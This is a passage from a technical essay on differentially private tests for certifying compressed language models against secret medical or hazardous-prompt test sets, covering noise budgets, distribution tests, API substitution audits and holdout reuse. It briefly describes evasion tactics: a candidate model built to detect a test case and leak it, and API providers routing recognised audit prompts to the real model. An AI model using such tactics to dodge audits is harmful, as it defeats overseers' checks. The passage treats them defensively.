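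Hiding the numbers and publishing only a pass or a fail does not strengthen the hospital's formal privacy guarantee. A candidate far outside the margin is very unlikely to pass, but replacing one case can still change that small probability by nearly the full factor of e^ε. A verdict does reveal less about the collection as a whole, which matters when the test items are hazardous prompts.

For medical cases, the numbers are probably worth publishing. Anyone can use them to check the arithmetic, and another hospital that had already chosen a two-point margin could apply it without asking for a new release. In the example above, the model would fail the test at that margin.

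All of this depends on the verdict using only noisy or public inputs. If the hospital publishes a noisy difference but calculates the interval from the exact number of disagreements, the verdict reveals information that the noise doesn't protect. The same is true if the hospital looks at the exact result and redraws the noise whenever the verdict seems wrong.

### Slices of the test

A model may pass the whole test despite a serious loss in one specialty, but a specialty with only 100 cases is too small to test separately with a two-point margin. At a discordance rate of 12%, the sampling error is 3.5 points, so the 90% interval extends 5.7 points either side of the observed difference without privacy noise. Noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and widens the interval to 7.4 points either side. For an 80% chance of passing a model that truly matches, the margin would have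 to be about 10 points without the noise and 13 with it.

Public evaluations already have this problem. Only 121 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons (7%) could certify equivalence within two points, and none of them included privacy noise.

The hospital can publish results for all ten specialties at ε = 1 each and still guarantee ε = 1 for every case, provided each case belongs to only one specialty. Replacing a case with another from the same specialty then changes only that specialty's result.

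This works only if the specialties don't overlap and each case's specialty stays fixed. The guarantee protects the content of a cardiology case, but not its specialty. Revealing the specialty is harmless in most cases, but may not be for an HIV clinic. If the hospital also publishes results by age band, each case counts in both sets of results, so the total privacy loss is 2ε however many bands there are. A patient with cases in several specialties also gets a weaker guarantee.

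With 260 cases in each of ten specialties and a discordance rate of one in five, noise at ε = 1 widens each interval from ±4.6 to ±4.9 points. Under the earlier plan, with a ten-point tolerance in each specialty, a model that truly matches then has about a 64% chance of passing all ten tests, down from 78%.

The hospital doesn't need a separate release for the overall result, because it can add up the ten noisy differences. The sum contains ten draws of noise instead of one, which raises the noise from 0.11 points to 0.34, but the chance of passing the overall test at three points falls only from 92% to 88%.

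### Rare failures

Suppose a safety institute holds 10,000 hazardous prompts, and the approved model gives dangerous help on ten of them. A two-percentage-point margin would be far too wide here because it allows about 200 additional failures, so a compressed model that failed on 150 prompts would pass easily.

The institute might instead require that the compressed model have fewer than ten additional failures, a margin of 0.1 percentage points. A non-inferiority test is enough for this, since fewer failures are welcome. If the compressed model also fails on ten prompts, all different from the original's, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 prompts. Without privacy noise, a compressed model with the same true failure rate as the original then passes about 70% of the time.

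Noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 2.8 prompts and reduces that chance to about 60%. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is 28 prompts, nearly three times the margin. A model that matches the original then passes only about 8% of the time, hardly more often than one exactly at the margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the institute would need roughly 12,400 prompts without privacy, 15,500 at ε = 1 and 77,000 at ε = 0.1. These are only planning figures, because normal approximations are crude for counts this small.

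The institute could instead test whether the compressed model fails on fewer than 20 prompts in 10,000, which is easier than comparing two models. The exact private test by Awan and Slavković can be used for this. Testing only one model reduces sampling error, and replacing a prompt changes the failure count by at most one, so the test needs half as much noise. A model with a true failure rate of 10 in 10,000 would pass about 75% of the time at ε = 1. The result doesn't show whether compression made the model worse, but an absolute limit may be more useful than a comparison for a safety decision.

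### Grades from a judge model

Many clinical answers can't be marked simply right or wrong, so the hospital might have another language model grade them from 0 to 10. The paired test still works, using the difference between the two models' grades on each case. Dividing these differences by 10 puts them between −1 and 1, so the sensitivity of their mean is again 2/n.

The number of disagreements no longer gives the variance, because grades can differ by a little or a lot. The hospital can instead publish a noisy sum of the squared differences. The worst replacement now changes a difference from 1 to −0.5, which changes the sum of the differences by 1.5 and the sum of the squares by 0.75. The total change is 2.25 instead of 2, so both numbers need 12.5% more noise. This is still much less noise than DP-TOST's method for means adds to a standard deviation.

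A judge model also makes mistakes, and these add to the variance. Singh gives a formula for the variance of the difference between two grades:

variance = true variance + 2 × (judge's error variance) × (1 − ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two answers. The errors largely cancel when the judge is too harsh on the whole case, but not when it misreads one answer. Singh proposed the formula but did not test it on real judges.

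Suppose the true differences between the models' grades have a standard deviation of one grade, and so do the judge's errors. The next table gives the number of cases needed for a margin of 0.2 grades and an 80% chance of passing a true match.

| Correlation of judge's errors | No privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 430 | 730 |

Privacy adds 39% in the first row and 70% in the second, compared with 2% for right-or-wrong scores at a discordance rate of 12%. The noise has to hide a change across the full scale from 0 to 10, even though typical differences are one or two grades. The noise also makes the estimated variance less reliable. With 890 cases, its standard deviation is about 12% of the variance, so anyone planning to rely on the test should first check the false-pass rate by simulation.

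Rank-based tests are less affected by this kind of noise. In one set of simulations in *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing*, the private signed-rank test needed only 8% as much data as the private t-test. But a signed-rank test tests whether the differences center on zero and doesn't measure their mean in grades, so the hospital couldn't use it directly to test a margin of 0.2 grades.

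The meaning of a 0.2-grade difference is also unclear. Singh points out that the steps on a rubric need not be equal. The step from 3 to 4 might separate a dangerous answer from a safe one, while the step from 8 to 9 separates two good ones. The clinicians would have to justify the margin in terms of the rubric. They would also have to check the judge for bias, because a bias toward the compressed model's writing style would raise its grades on every case, and adding more cases would not average out the error.

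The test doesn't work for some graded scores because they aren't averages over items. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, combines word-sequence counts and text lengths from all the items before it computes a score, so the sensitivity of 2/n doesn't apply.

### Models that answer differently on each run

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a case right on one run and wrong on the next. If the approved model gets a case right 80% of the time, two runs of that model will disagree on it 32% of the time. Some of the disagreement between the approved and compressed models comes from this randomness rather than from compression.

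Wang separates error into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging many answers to each question reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. Wang found that prediction noise was larger for most pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

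Averaging can therefore make a small test much more sensitive. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 items. Wang estimates that for two typical models with scores near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

Averaging each model's eight right-or-wrong answers to a case does not increase the privacy loss. The average still lies between 0 and 1, so one case can change the mean difference by at most 2/n, however many times each model answers it. Publishing the eight runs as separate results would be a mistake, because the total privacy loss would then be 8ε.

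Suppose the variance of 0.12 in the two-point example consists of 0.04 from data noise and 0.08 from prediction noise. If each model answers every case eight times, the prediction part falls to 0.01 and the total to 0.05. The averaged scores need the same slightly larger privacy noise as grades. At ε = 1, the number of cases required falls from 2,630 to about 1,240. The models must produce almost four times as many answers, but a hospital can buy computing time more easily than it can write another 1,400 cases.

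Averaging helps much less under strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, averaging the same eight answers per case reduces the number of cases needed only from 5,620 to about 5,220, because most of the remaining error is privacy noise. The hospital can reduce this noise only by adding cases or accepting a larger ε.

A hospital could also reduce prediction noise by fixing the random seed or by making the model always choose its most likely next word. Wang considers these methods brittle because they work only for exactly the same model. Always choosing the most likely word can also change the average score, and taking a majority vote over several answers changes it too. If doctors will see a single random answer, the certificate should describe the average quality of such answers.

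### Keeping one item from affecting another

The sensitivity of 2/n assumes that each case affects only its own score, which is false if a model remembers earlier cases. A dishonest developer could build a candidate that answers normally until it sees the suspected patient and then gives nonsense for the rest of the test. If that patient's case came early, the score would drop by up to 85 points, and noise of 0.11 points would be too small to hide the drop.

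The hospital therefore has to start every case in a fresh session, with no memory or files carried over from earlier ones. The judge model also has to start fresh for each case, and the scoring rule has to grade each case independently. Grading on a curve, for example, lets one case change the grades of all the others. Running cases together in a batch can also let one slightly affect another through rounding, so the strictest version of the test runs them one at a time. The hospital, or someone it trusts, has to control the software that passes cases to the model rather than rely on the developer's promise to clear the memory, because the privacy guarantee has to hold even for a candidate built to break it.

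## Private tests of whole output distributions

Two models can have the same mean score and still affect patients differently. Suppose the approved model gets each of two cases right half the time, while the compressed model always gets the first right and the second wrong. Their mean scores match, but the compressed model is worse for patients like the one in the second case. Models can also differ in ways that the scoring rule ignores, such as how often their answers include advice to see a doctor.

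A stricter comparison tests whether the two models' outputs follow the same distribution, meaning that for every prompt, both models give each possible reply with the same probability. If they do, their mean scores match under every possible scoring rule.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this comparison to audit companies that serve other developers' models through an API. These companies might quantize a model to save money, or add a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written), without telling their customers.

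The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. The auditor then scores the similarity of pairs of replies with a function called a kernel, and uses the scores to compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To do this, the auditor adds the average similarity between two reference replies to the average similarity between two API replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference reply and an API reply.

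Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and the API answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the kernel is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match 58% of the time, two API answers match 52% of the time, and a reference answer matches an API answer 54% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. It would be zero if the distributions were the same, but even then samples would rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

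For longer replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word). This kernel needs few samples, but it can miss real differences. Suppose one model writes "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid ibuprofen" the other half, while another writes "avoid aspirin" half the time and "take ibuprofen" the other half. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the distance between them is zero even though their advice is reversed.

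In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. It could also detect brief additional training, usually before the model had finished its first pass through the new data.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the reference as an entirely different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers disclosed that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. They did not share the results with any provider before publication.

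A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs had similar accuracy but very different outputs, often because both endpoints were nearly always wrong but gave different wrong answers.

The test also has the wrong null hypothesis for the hospital's purpose. The null hypothesis is that the two models' output distributions are identical, but compression changes a model's output distribution, so even an excellent compressed model would fail with enough replies.

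### Later audits

Later audits have focused on providers that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists resistance to evasion among the requirements for a good audit, along with low rates of false accusations and missed substitutions. A provider could recognize unusual audit prompts and send only those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns, or it could mix replies from several models.

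*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the second tactic. It looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider replaced 10% of replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

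Honest providers also change a model's text by adding their own system prompts, which are standing instructions hidden from users. *AgentProv* (2026) found that these prompts caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It instead applies an MMD test to the model's choices of software tool, and the test distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs evaluated.

A hospital could use such an audit after certification to check for a substituted model. But these audits test for differences, and none is designed to keep the prompts secret.

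### Private closeness testing

Theoretical computer scientists have studied private comparisons of distributions under the name closeness testing. Two groups published the first private methods independently: Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2017), in *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, and Aliakbarpour, Diakonikolas and Rubinfeld (2017), in *Differentially Private Identity and Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions*. Both assume that there are k possible outputs and that the tester receives independent samples from two unknown distributions. (In identity testing, an easier problem, one distribution is already known.)

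The tester must usually return "same" if the distributions are identical and "different" if they are at least α apart. Acharya and colleagues measure α in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. This distance is 0.1 in the yes-or-no example. If it were 0.03, the models' accuracies would differ by at most three percentage points under any right-or-wrong scoring rule.

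The method of Aliakbarpour and colleagues counts how often each output appears in the two samples. An output that appears X times in one and Y times in the other contributes

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y).

If the distributions are the same, random variation alone makes (X − Y)² average about X + Y, so the contributions average about zero. An output with counts of 12 and 4 contributes 3. The tester sums the contributions, adds Laplace noise with scale 8/ε, and answers "different" if the total exceeds a threshold. The noise can be this small because changing one sample changes only two counts, each by one.

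Huanyu Zhang, one of the authors of the Acharya paper, later found a method with the best possible sample size up to a constant factor. Canonne and Sun (2023), in *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints*, give the number of samples it needs from each distribution as proportional to the largest of five terms:

√k/α², k^(2/3)/α^(4/3), √k/(α√ε), k^(1/3)/(α^(4/3) ε^(2/3)) and 1/(αε).

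The first two terms describe how many samples the test needs without privacy. Privacy adds little to that number unless one of the other three terms is at least as large. The table compares the terms without the unknown constant, so its entries show relative sizes, not the number of samples a real test would need.

| Possible outputs, k | Distance, α | Largest term without privacy | Largest privacy term, ε = 1 | Largest privacy term, ε = 0.1 |
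|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3,200 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 12,600 | 630 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 215,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 543,000 | 20,000 | 63,000 |

With a million possible outputs, the test can work with fewer samples than there are outputs, because it doesn't have to estimate every probability. But this doesn't help with free text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible replies of 50 tokens, and even the square root of that number is far too many samples to collect. An item holder has to either sort replies into a manageable number of categories, such as the action the model recommends, or use a kernel.

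*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2023) gives a private version of the kernel test, which adds noise to the real distance and to the distance from every shuffle. Kim and Schrab prove that if only the final verdict is published, the noise on each distance needs to be only twice what a single release would require, however many shuffles there are. The more obvious approach, splitting the privacy budget among all the distances, would give each one only a thousandth of ε with 999 shuffles.

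For a kernel between 0 and 1 and 2,600 replies from each model, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0015 at ε = 1. Their distance is the square root of the one above, so the yes-or-no example would give 0.14. They also prove that privacy doesn't change how fast the smallest detectable distance shrinks with more data, as long as ε is larger than about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for 2,600 replies. However, they treat each reply as a separate record and still test for identical distributions.

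### Models that output a number

Some medical models output a number, such as a patient's risk of relapse, that can take infinitely many values. Two continuous distributions can differ by tiny amounts in so many places that no realistic sample would reveal the differences. *Differentially Private Equivalence Testing for Continuous Distributions and Applications* (Omer and Sheffet, 2024) therefore uses a coarser distance. For each way of dividing the number line into k intervals, the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities in each interval are added up, and the distance is the largest of these sums.

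Their method adapts a non-private algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Nikishkin. It has two stages:

1. Sort all the outputs from both models and compare each one with the next. A pair from the same model counts +1 and a pair from different models counts −1. If the distributions match, the order is random and the total is near zero. A high total means that each model's outputs cluster together. One record can change this total by at most six, so Laplace noise with scale 6/ε is enough.
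2. Cut the line into bins, draw a random subset of the outputs in each bin, and compare how many came from each model. If the counts don't reveal a difference, merge neighbouring bins and try again. The small bins can reveal local differences and the large ones can reveal broad shifts.

The second stage is hard to make private because it uses the data to choose the cuts. In the original algorithm, the cuts are data points, so changing one record can greatly change the bins. Omer and Sheffet cut by rank instead, for example after every hundredth output. Changing one record then changes each bin only slightly, but it can change all of them. Replacing the lowest output with a new highest one moves every other output down one rank, so every bin loses one output and gains another.

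They solve this by flipping a coin at each cut to decide whether to move it up by one rank. The privacy proof compares the coin flips for the old and new datasets. At each cut, the flips have a one-in-four chance of exactly cancelling the change in rank. From that cut on, the proof can match the flips so that the bins are identical until near the other end of the line, where the same argument applies in reverse. The chance of going j cuts without a cancellation is (3/4)^j, which falls below one in two million after about 50 cuts. So one record nearly always affects only about 50 bins at each end.

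The small remaining chance means that the method satisfies a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows an extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows with the largest of

k^(4/5)/α^(6/5), √k/α², k^(2/3)/(α ε^(1/3)), k^(1/3)/(α^(4/3) ε^(2/3)) and √k/(αε).

The first two terms are again the sample size needed without privacy. With ten intervals and a distance of 0.1, the privacy terms are about as large as the first two when ε is 0.1. The simpler approach of running the non-private test on separate samples, much as the Test of Tests does, multiplies the sample size by about 1/ε.

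No hospital could run the algorithm as written, because with δ set to one in a million, it would need more than 10^17 samples in this example. The formula for the second stage includes a factor of ten million and the sixth power of a logarithm, and Omer and Sheffet did not try to reduce the constants. Their result is important mainly as a proof that the comparison is possible. On an unbounded continuous range, even publishing a private median is impossible.

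### Two meanings of "equivalence test"

Omer and Sheffet's "equivalence test" is a closeness test, which distinguishes identical distributions from distant ones and gives no guarantee for the cases in between. Drug regulators use the term differently. In TOST, two models pass if there is enough evidence that they differ by less than the margin, even if they aren't identical.

A result of "same" therefore does not by itself certify that two distributions are within a margin. In an ordinary significance test such as Model Equality Testing, that result puts no limit on the distance, because a small sample can produce it even when the distributions are far apart. A closeness test provides some evidence, because its theorem limits how often it returns "same" for distributions at least α apart. But that limit is one in three for Omer and Sheffet and one in ten for Acharya and colleagues, compared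 with one in twenty for TOST.

An item holder could lower the error rate by repeating the test on new samples and taking a majority vote. If it also knew the constants in the sample size, it could treat "same" as valid evidence that the distance is below α. However, a developer's compressed model might never pass, even if it were good.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, each model supplies a sample of 20,000, and the method of Aliakbarpour and colleagues is set to detect a total variation distance of 0.1. The compressed model matches the approved one except that 1% of the time it replaces a common reply with one that the approved model never gives. The distance between the models is then 0.01, a tenth of what the test is set to detect. The new reply appears about 200 times in one sample and never in the other, so it adds about 199 to the test's total, which is above the threshold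 of 182. By an original calculation, the test rejects the match about two times in three at ε = 1. An identical model would almost always pass.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) combines the kernel distance with the regulator's kind of test. Its null hypothesis is that the distance is at least some margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the distributions are close. A version based on the normal approximation passed distributions at the margin too often when the margin was small. A second version estimates the sampling error by bootstrapping, or resampling the data, and requires the measured distance to be below the margin by at least that much. This version controlled the false-pass rate but was less likely to pass distributions that were close.

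They also suggest setting the margin to the smallest distance that the test has enough power to certify. This resembles Lakens's rule for means and has the same drawback when used for a certificate. Their tests do not add privacy noise.

### The price of tolerance

Computer scientists have their own remedy, called tolerant testing, which uses two distances instead of one. A tolerant closeness test must usually answer "close" if the distributions are at most α₁ apart and "far" if they are at least α₂ apart. The smaller distance, α₁, ensures that a developer's slightly different model will usually pass, and the larger, α₂, acts as the margin. The test still guarantees nothing for distances between α₁ and α₂.

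Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost almost exactly. Let ρ = α₁/α₂². Up to constants, a tolerant closeness test needs the usual number of samples plus an extra amount that is at most

k × max(ρ, ρ²)

and at least that amount divided by log k. Surprisingly, the cost depends on α₁/α₂² and not on the simple ratio of the two distances. When α₁ is half of α₂ and both are fixed, the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) describes a similar jump for testing whether a distribution is uniform, from about √k samples to nearly k.

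These estimates use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.2 in Canonne and colleagues' distance, which is twice the total variation distance, and leave out constants. With a million possible outputs, tolerance raises the sample size from about 86,000 to between 540,000 and 6.3 million. With 1,000 outputs, it raises the sample size from about 860 to between 1,800 and 7,100. A very small tolerance does not raise the sample size, but for identity testing with a million outputs, that tolerance is only about 0.001, far too strict for a typical compressed model.

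This is another reason for the hospital to sort replies into a few clinically meaningful categories. It should then compare the models case by case, because a model that sends the wrong patients to the emergency department could still match the other model's overall rate of recommending emergency care.

A literature search found no published private tolerant closeness test. The Test of Tests could convert a non-private test into a private one, but the private version could need several times as many samples.

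### Whose data the noise protects

In the usual theory of private closeness testing, each sample is one person's record. In an AI evaluation, each sample is a model output, but the secret is the prompt that produced it. The noise should therefore protect the hospital's cases and the patients they describe. It doesn't protect the developer's model, and the published distance is meant to show how differently the two models behave.

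Suppose each of the two models answers every case ten times. Replacing one case can change all 20 replies, so a privacy guarantee per reply is far weaker per case. To protect each case fully, the test must treat all the replies to it as one record. Similarly, a guarantee per case is weaker for a patient who supplied 20 cases.

Privacy researchers have studied the same problem for people who each contribute several data points. In *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy*, Canonne, Gentle and Singhal (2025) test distributions while protecting each person's whole batch, and note that this is much harder than protecting single points. People in their setup add noise to their own data before sending it. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) also protects whole batches, but it estimates a distribution rather than testing whether two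 match.

Canonne and Sun allow the two samples to have different values of ε, and one of them may need no privacy, for example if it comes from a simulation. The hospital can't use this to reduce the amount of data it needs, because both models answer the same secret cases.

Repeated replies also break the assumption of independent samples from a single distribution. Ten replies to one case give information about only that case, so ten replies to each of 2,600 cases are less informative than one reply to each of 26,000 cases.

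### A private margin for output distributions

The hospital could handle both problems by computing the kernel distance separately for each case and averaging the results. The construction below is original, and nobody has tested it on real models.

Clinicians sort the replies into categories, and the kernel is 1 if two replies are in the same category and 0 otherwise. For each case, the hospital calculates the MMD distance from ten replies per model. It never compares a reply with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. With ten replies, the result for one case always lies between −0.2 and 2. Replacing a case can therefore change the average over n cases by at most 2.2/n, so the hospital adds Laplace noise with scale 2.2/(nε) to the average.

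The compressed model passes if the noisy average plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. The test needs only an upper limit, because a true distance can't be negative. As with the paired test, the standard error must include the sampling error and the noise.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the distances vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 2,600 cases, a model with exactly the same output distribution would pass more than 99% of the time at ε = 1, about 64% at ε = 0.25 and 16% at ε = 0.1. A model whose true average distance is 0.005 would pass about 70% of the time at ε = 1. These figures are for a known standard deviation, but the hospital would have to estimate it privately, as it does for graded scores, and that would require somewhat more noise.

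The margin is harder to interpret than a difference in accuracy. If every case has two possible answers, a distance of 0.01 could mean that the compressed model's probabilities are about seven percentage points off on every case. It could also mean that the model matches exactly on 2,587 cases and always gives the opposite answer on the other 13. The normal approximation would be rough in the second situation because so few cases account for the entire distance. More importantly, clinicians might accept the first difference and reject the second, so the hospital would still need separate tests for its most serious cases.

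## Certifying many models on one test set

A developer that updates its model every month will want a new certificate for each update, and the hospital may deal with several developers. Clinicians can't write 2,600 new cases each time, so the hospital will want to reuse the old ones, but every reuse reveals a little more about the cases.

### Adding up the privacy cost

Suppose the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points to each published difference. If the models disagree on one case in five, the noise raises the total error by only about 6%, and a model that truly matches still passes at the three-point margin 89% of the time.

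Replacing one case can change the difference by 2/2,600, or 0.077 percentage points, so with Laplace noise each certificate uses ε = 0.36. Under basic composition the epsilons add, so fifty certificates use a total of ε = 18.

Basic composition assumes that every certificate reveals as much as it can about the same case, always in the same direction. In practice the noise makes some results misleading, and over many releases the misleading results partly cancel the revealing ones. The hospital can take credit for this if it accepts the weaker (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, works well with this kind of accounting. For k certificates with sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ, a standard formula is

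ρ = kΔ² / (2σ²) and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With fifty certificates, noise of 0.3 points and δ set to one in a million, ρ is 1.64 and ε is about 11, or 9.8 by an exact calculation. The same accounting lowers the Laplace total only from 18 to about 17.

| Certificates | Total ε, Laplace (basic composition) | Total ε, Gaussian (δ = one in a million) | Best guess about one case, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
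| 1 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 50 | 18 | 11 | 82% |
| 200 | 73 | 26 | 97% |

Gaussian noise is the more expensive choice at first and becomes cheaper from the seventeenth certificate.

A total of 11 would allow a 10% suspicion to rise above 99.9%, but the last column gives a more realistic picture. It assumes that a developer uses every certificate to find out which of two equally likely cases is on the test, and builds each candidate to make the answer as visible as possible. Averaging fifty results reduces the noise from 7.8 cases to 1.1, and the developer then guesses right 82% of the time, which is a serious leak but far from certainty. For a patient with two cases on the test, the figure rises to 97%.

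If the hospital required a total of ε = 1 for all fifty certificates, the noise on each would be 5.4 points with Laplace noise and 2.9 with Gaussian. No model could pass a three-point margin with either. More cases would help, because ρ depends on k/n², where n is the number of cases. With twice as many cases, the hospital could issue four times as many certificates for the same Gaussian total.

### Leakage and overfitting

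Leakage harms the patients whose cases are on the test. Reusing the test also causes overfitting, where a developer's models come to suit these particular cases and their certificates become weaker evidence of how the models will perform on new patients. Even a well-intentioned developer who keeps submitting slightly inferior versions will eventually pass by luck. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this happened in nearly every trial of a hundred attempts.

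*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that differential privacy limits overfitting as well as leakage. Suppose a developer uses the published results to build a new model. Under differential privacy, replacing one test case with a fresh case from the same population before the test would change the chance of ending up with any particular model by at most a factor of e^ε. The model therefore can't do much better on a test case than on a fresh one. Averaged over all the cases, its expected score on the test is at most e^ε times its expected score on new patients.

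That limit is useful only when ε is tiny. At a total ε of 0.03, a model that is right for 80% of new patients has an expected test score of at most 82.4%. At a total of 1, the limit is above 100%, so it rules out no score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a version that holds with high probability instead of on average. That version needs a total ε of 0.03 and about 5,300 cases to keep a score within three points of the truth with 95% confidence. A privacy budget that protects patients well can therefore be much too large to guarantee anything about overfitting.

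### Thresholdout

The same paper introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that makes a test set last longer by revealing as little of it as possible. An analyst can study a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the holdout set, which plays the part of the hospital's secret cases. For each model the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
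2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, adding noise to both the gap and the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score with noise and subtracts one from a budget, B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose models don't overfit learns only that they don't.

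Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and classified records by a majority vote of those attributes. With an ordinary holdout set, the resulting model appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

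Under Thresholdout's theorem, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. However, the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 14 million cases for fifty questions, a budget of one, three-point accuracy and 95% confidence. In the experiment, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold and the error tolerance lower than the proof requires, and they say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method could help a hospital, but it is one experiment on artificial data.

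### Paying for passes and not for failures

Thresholdout uses little privacy budget because it relies on the sparse vector technique, a standard tool in differential privacy. The technique checks whether each number in a series is above a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to each number, and reports only "above" or "below". Answers of "below" use almost no budget, however many there are, because although replacing one case might move every number up slightly, a single small change in the threshold's noise would offset all of those moves. An answer of "above" does use budget, and the algorithm then draws new noise for the threshold.

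This fits a pass-or-fail certificate well, because the hospital can make a pass the answer that uses privacy budget. The adaptation below is original, and nobody has tested it on real models. The hospital takes the absolute difference between the two models and passes the candidate if the noisy value is far enough inside the margin. It sets the threshold by assuming a fixed discordance rate, such as one in five. It fails any candidate that disagrees with the approved model more often than that. Both conditions fit into one question, because replacing a case changes the difference and the discordance rate by at most 2/n each.

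With a total ε of 1, the hospital can reject any number of candidates and then pass one. The combined noise on each verdict has a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Fifty separate verdicts with the same amount of Laplace noise would require a total ε of about 11.

The saving in privacy budget disappears if most candidates pass. Five passes use five times as much budget as one, so the hospital would have to accept a total of ε = 5 or add five times as much noise. If it expects most models to pass, it can reverse the rule so that failures use the budget instead of passes.

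The sparse vector technique limits leakage, but the hospital still has to guard against models that pass by chance. A developer who has only been told "fail" could have written down the whole sequence of candidates in advance, because there is only one possible history before the first pass. The hospital can therefore treat fifty attempts as fifty fixed candidates and test each at 0.1% instead of 5%, even if the developer chose each one after seeing the previous verdict. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument in a second algorithm, SparseValidate. The number of possible histories grows quickly once some candidates pass. There are about 230,000 ways to arrange up to four passes among 49 earlier verdicts, and the worst-case correction would have to allow for all of them.

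With noise at ε = 1 and a discordance rate of one in five, even the correction for fifty attempts makes the interval wider than the three-point margin, so no candidate can pass. If the models disagree on only 4.8% of cases and the hospital sets the threshold for that rate, a model that truly matches has about a 74% chance of passing each attempt. One test set can therefore support many attempts when the candidates are close copies, but with looser copies the error correction limits the number of attempts before the privacy budget does.

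### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that publishes only clear improvements. If a new submection's error is below the lowest published error by more than a given step, the leaderboard publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old error again. With a published error of 15% and a step of one percentage point, an error of 14.5% changes nothing, while an error of 13.8% lowers the published figure to 14%.

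The error can't fall below zero, so the record can change only a limited number of times, which gives contestants little information to overfit to. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the gap between the published record and the best submission's true error stays within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), for k submissions and n test items. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make this gap grow in proportion to √(k/n), which rises much faster with the number of submissions. As with Thresholdout, the guarantee is weak on a small test. For fifty submissions and 2,600 test items, it allows a gap of more than 20 points.

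Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new record only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. They call this rule a heuristic, because the usual theory of significance tests doesn't hold once contestants adapt to the results.

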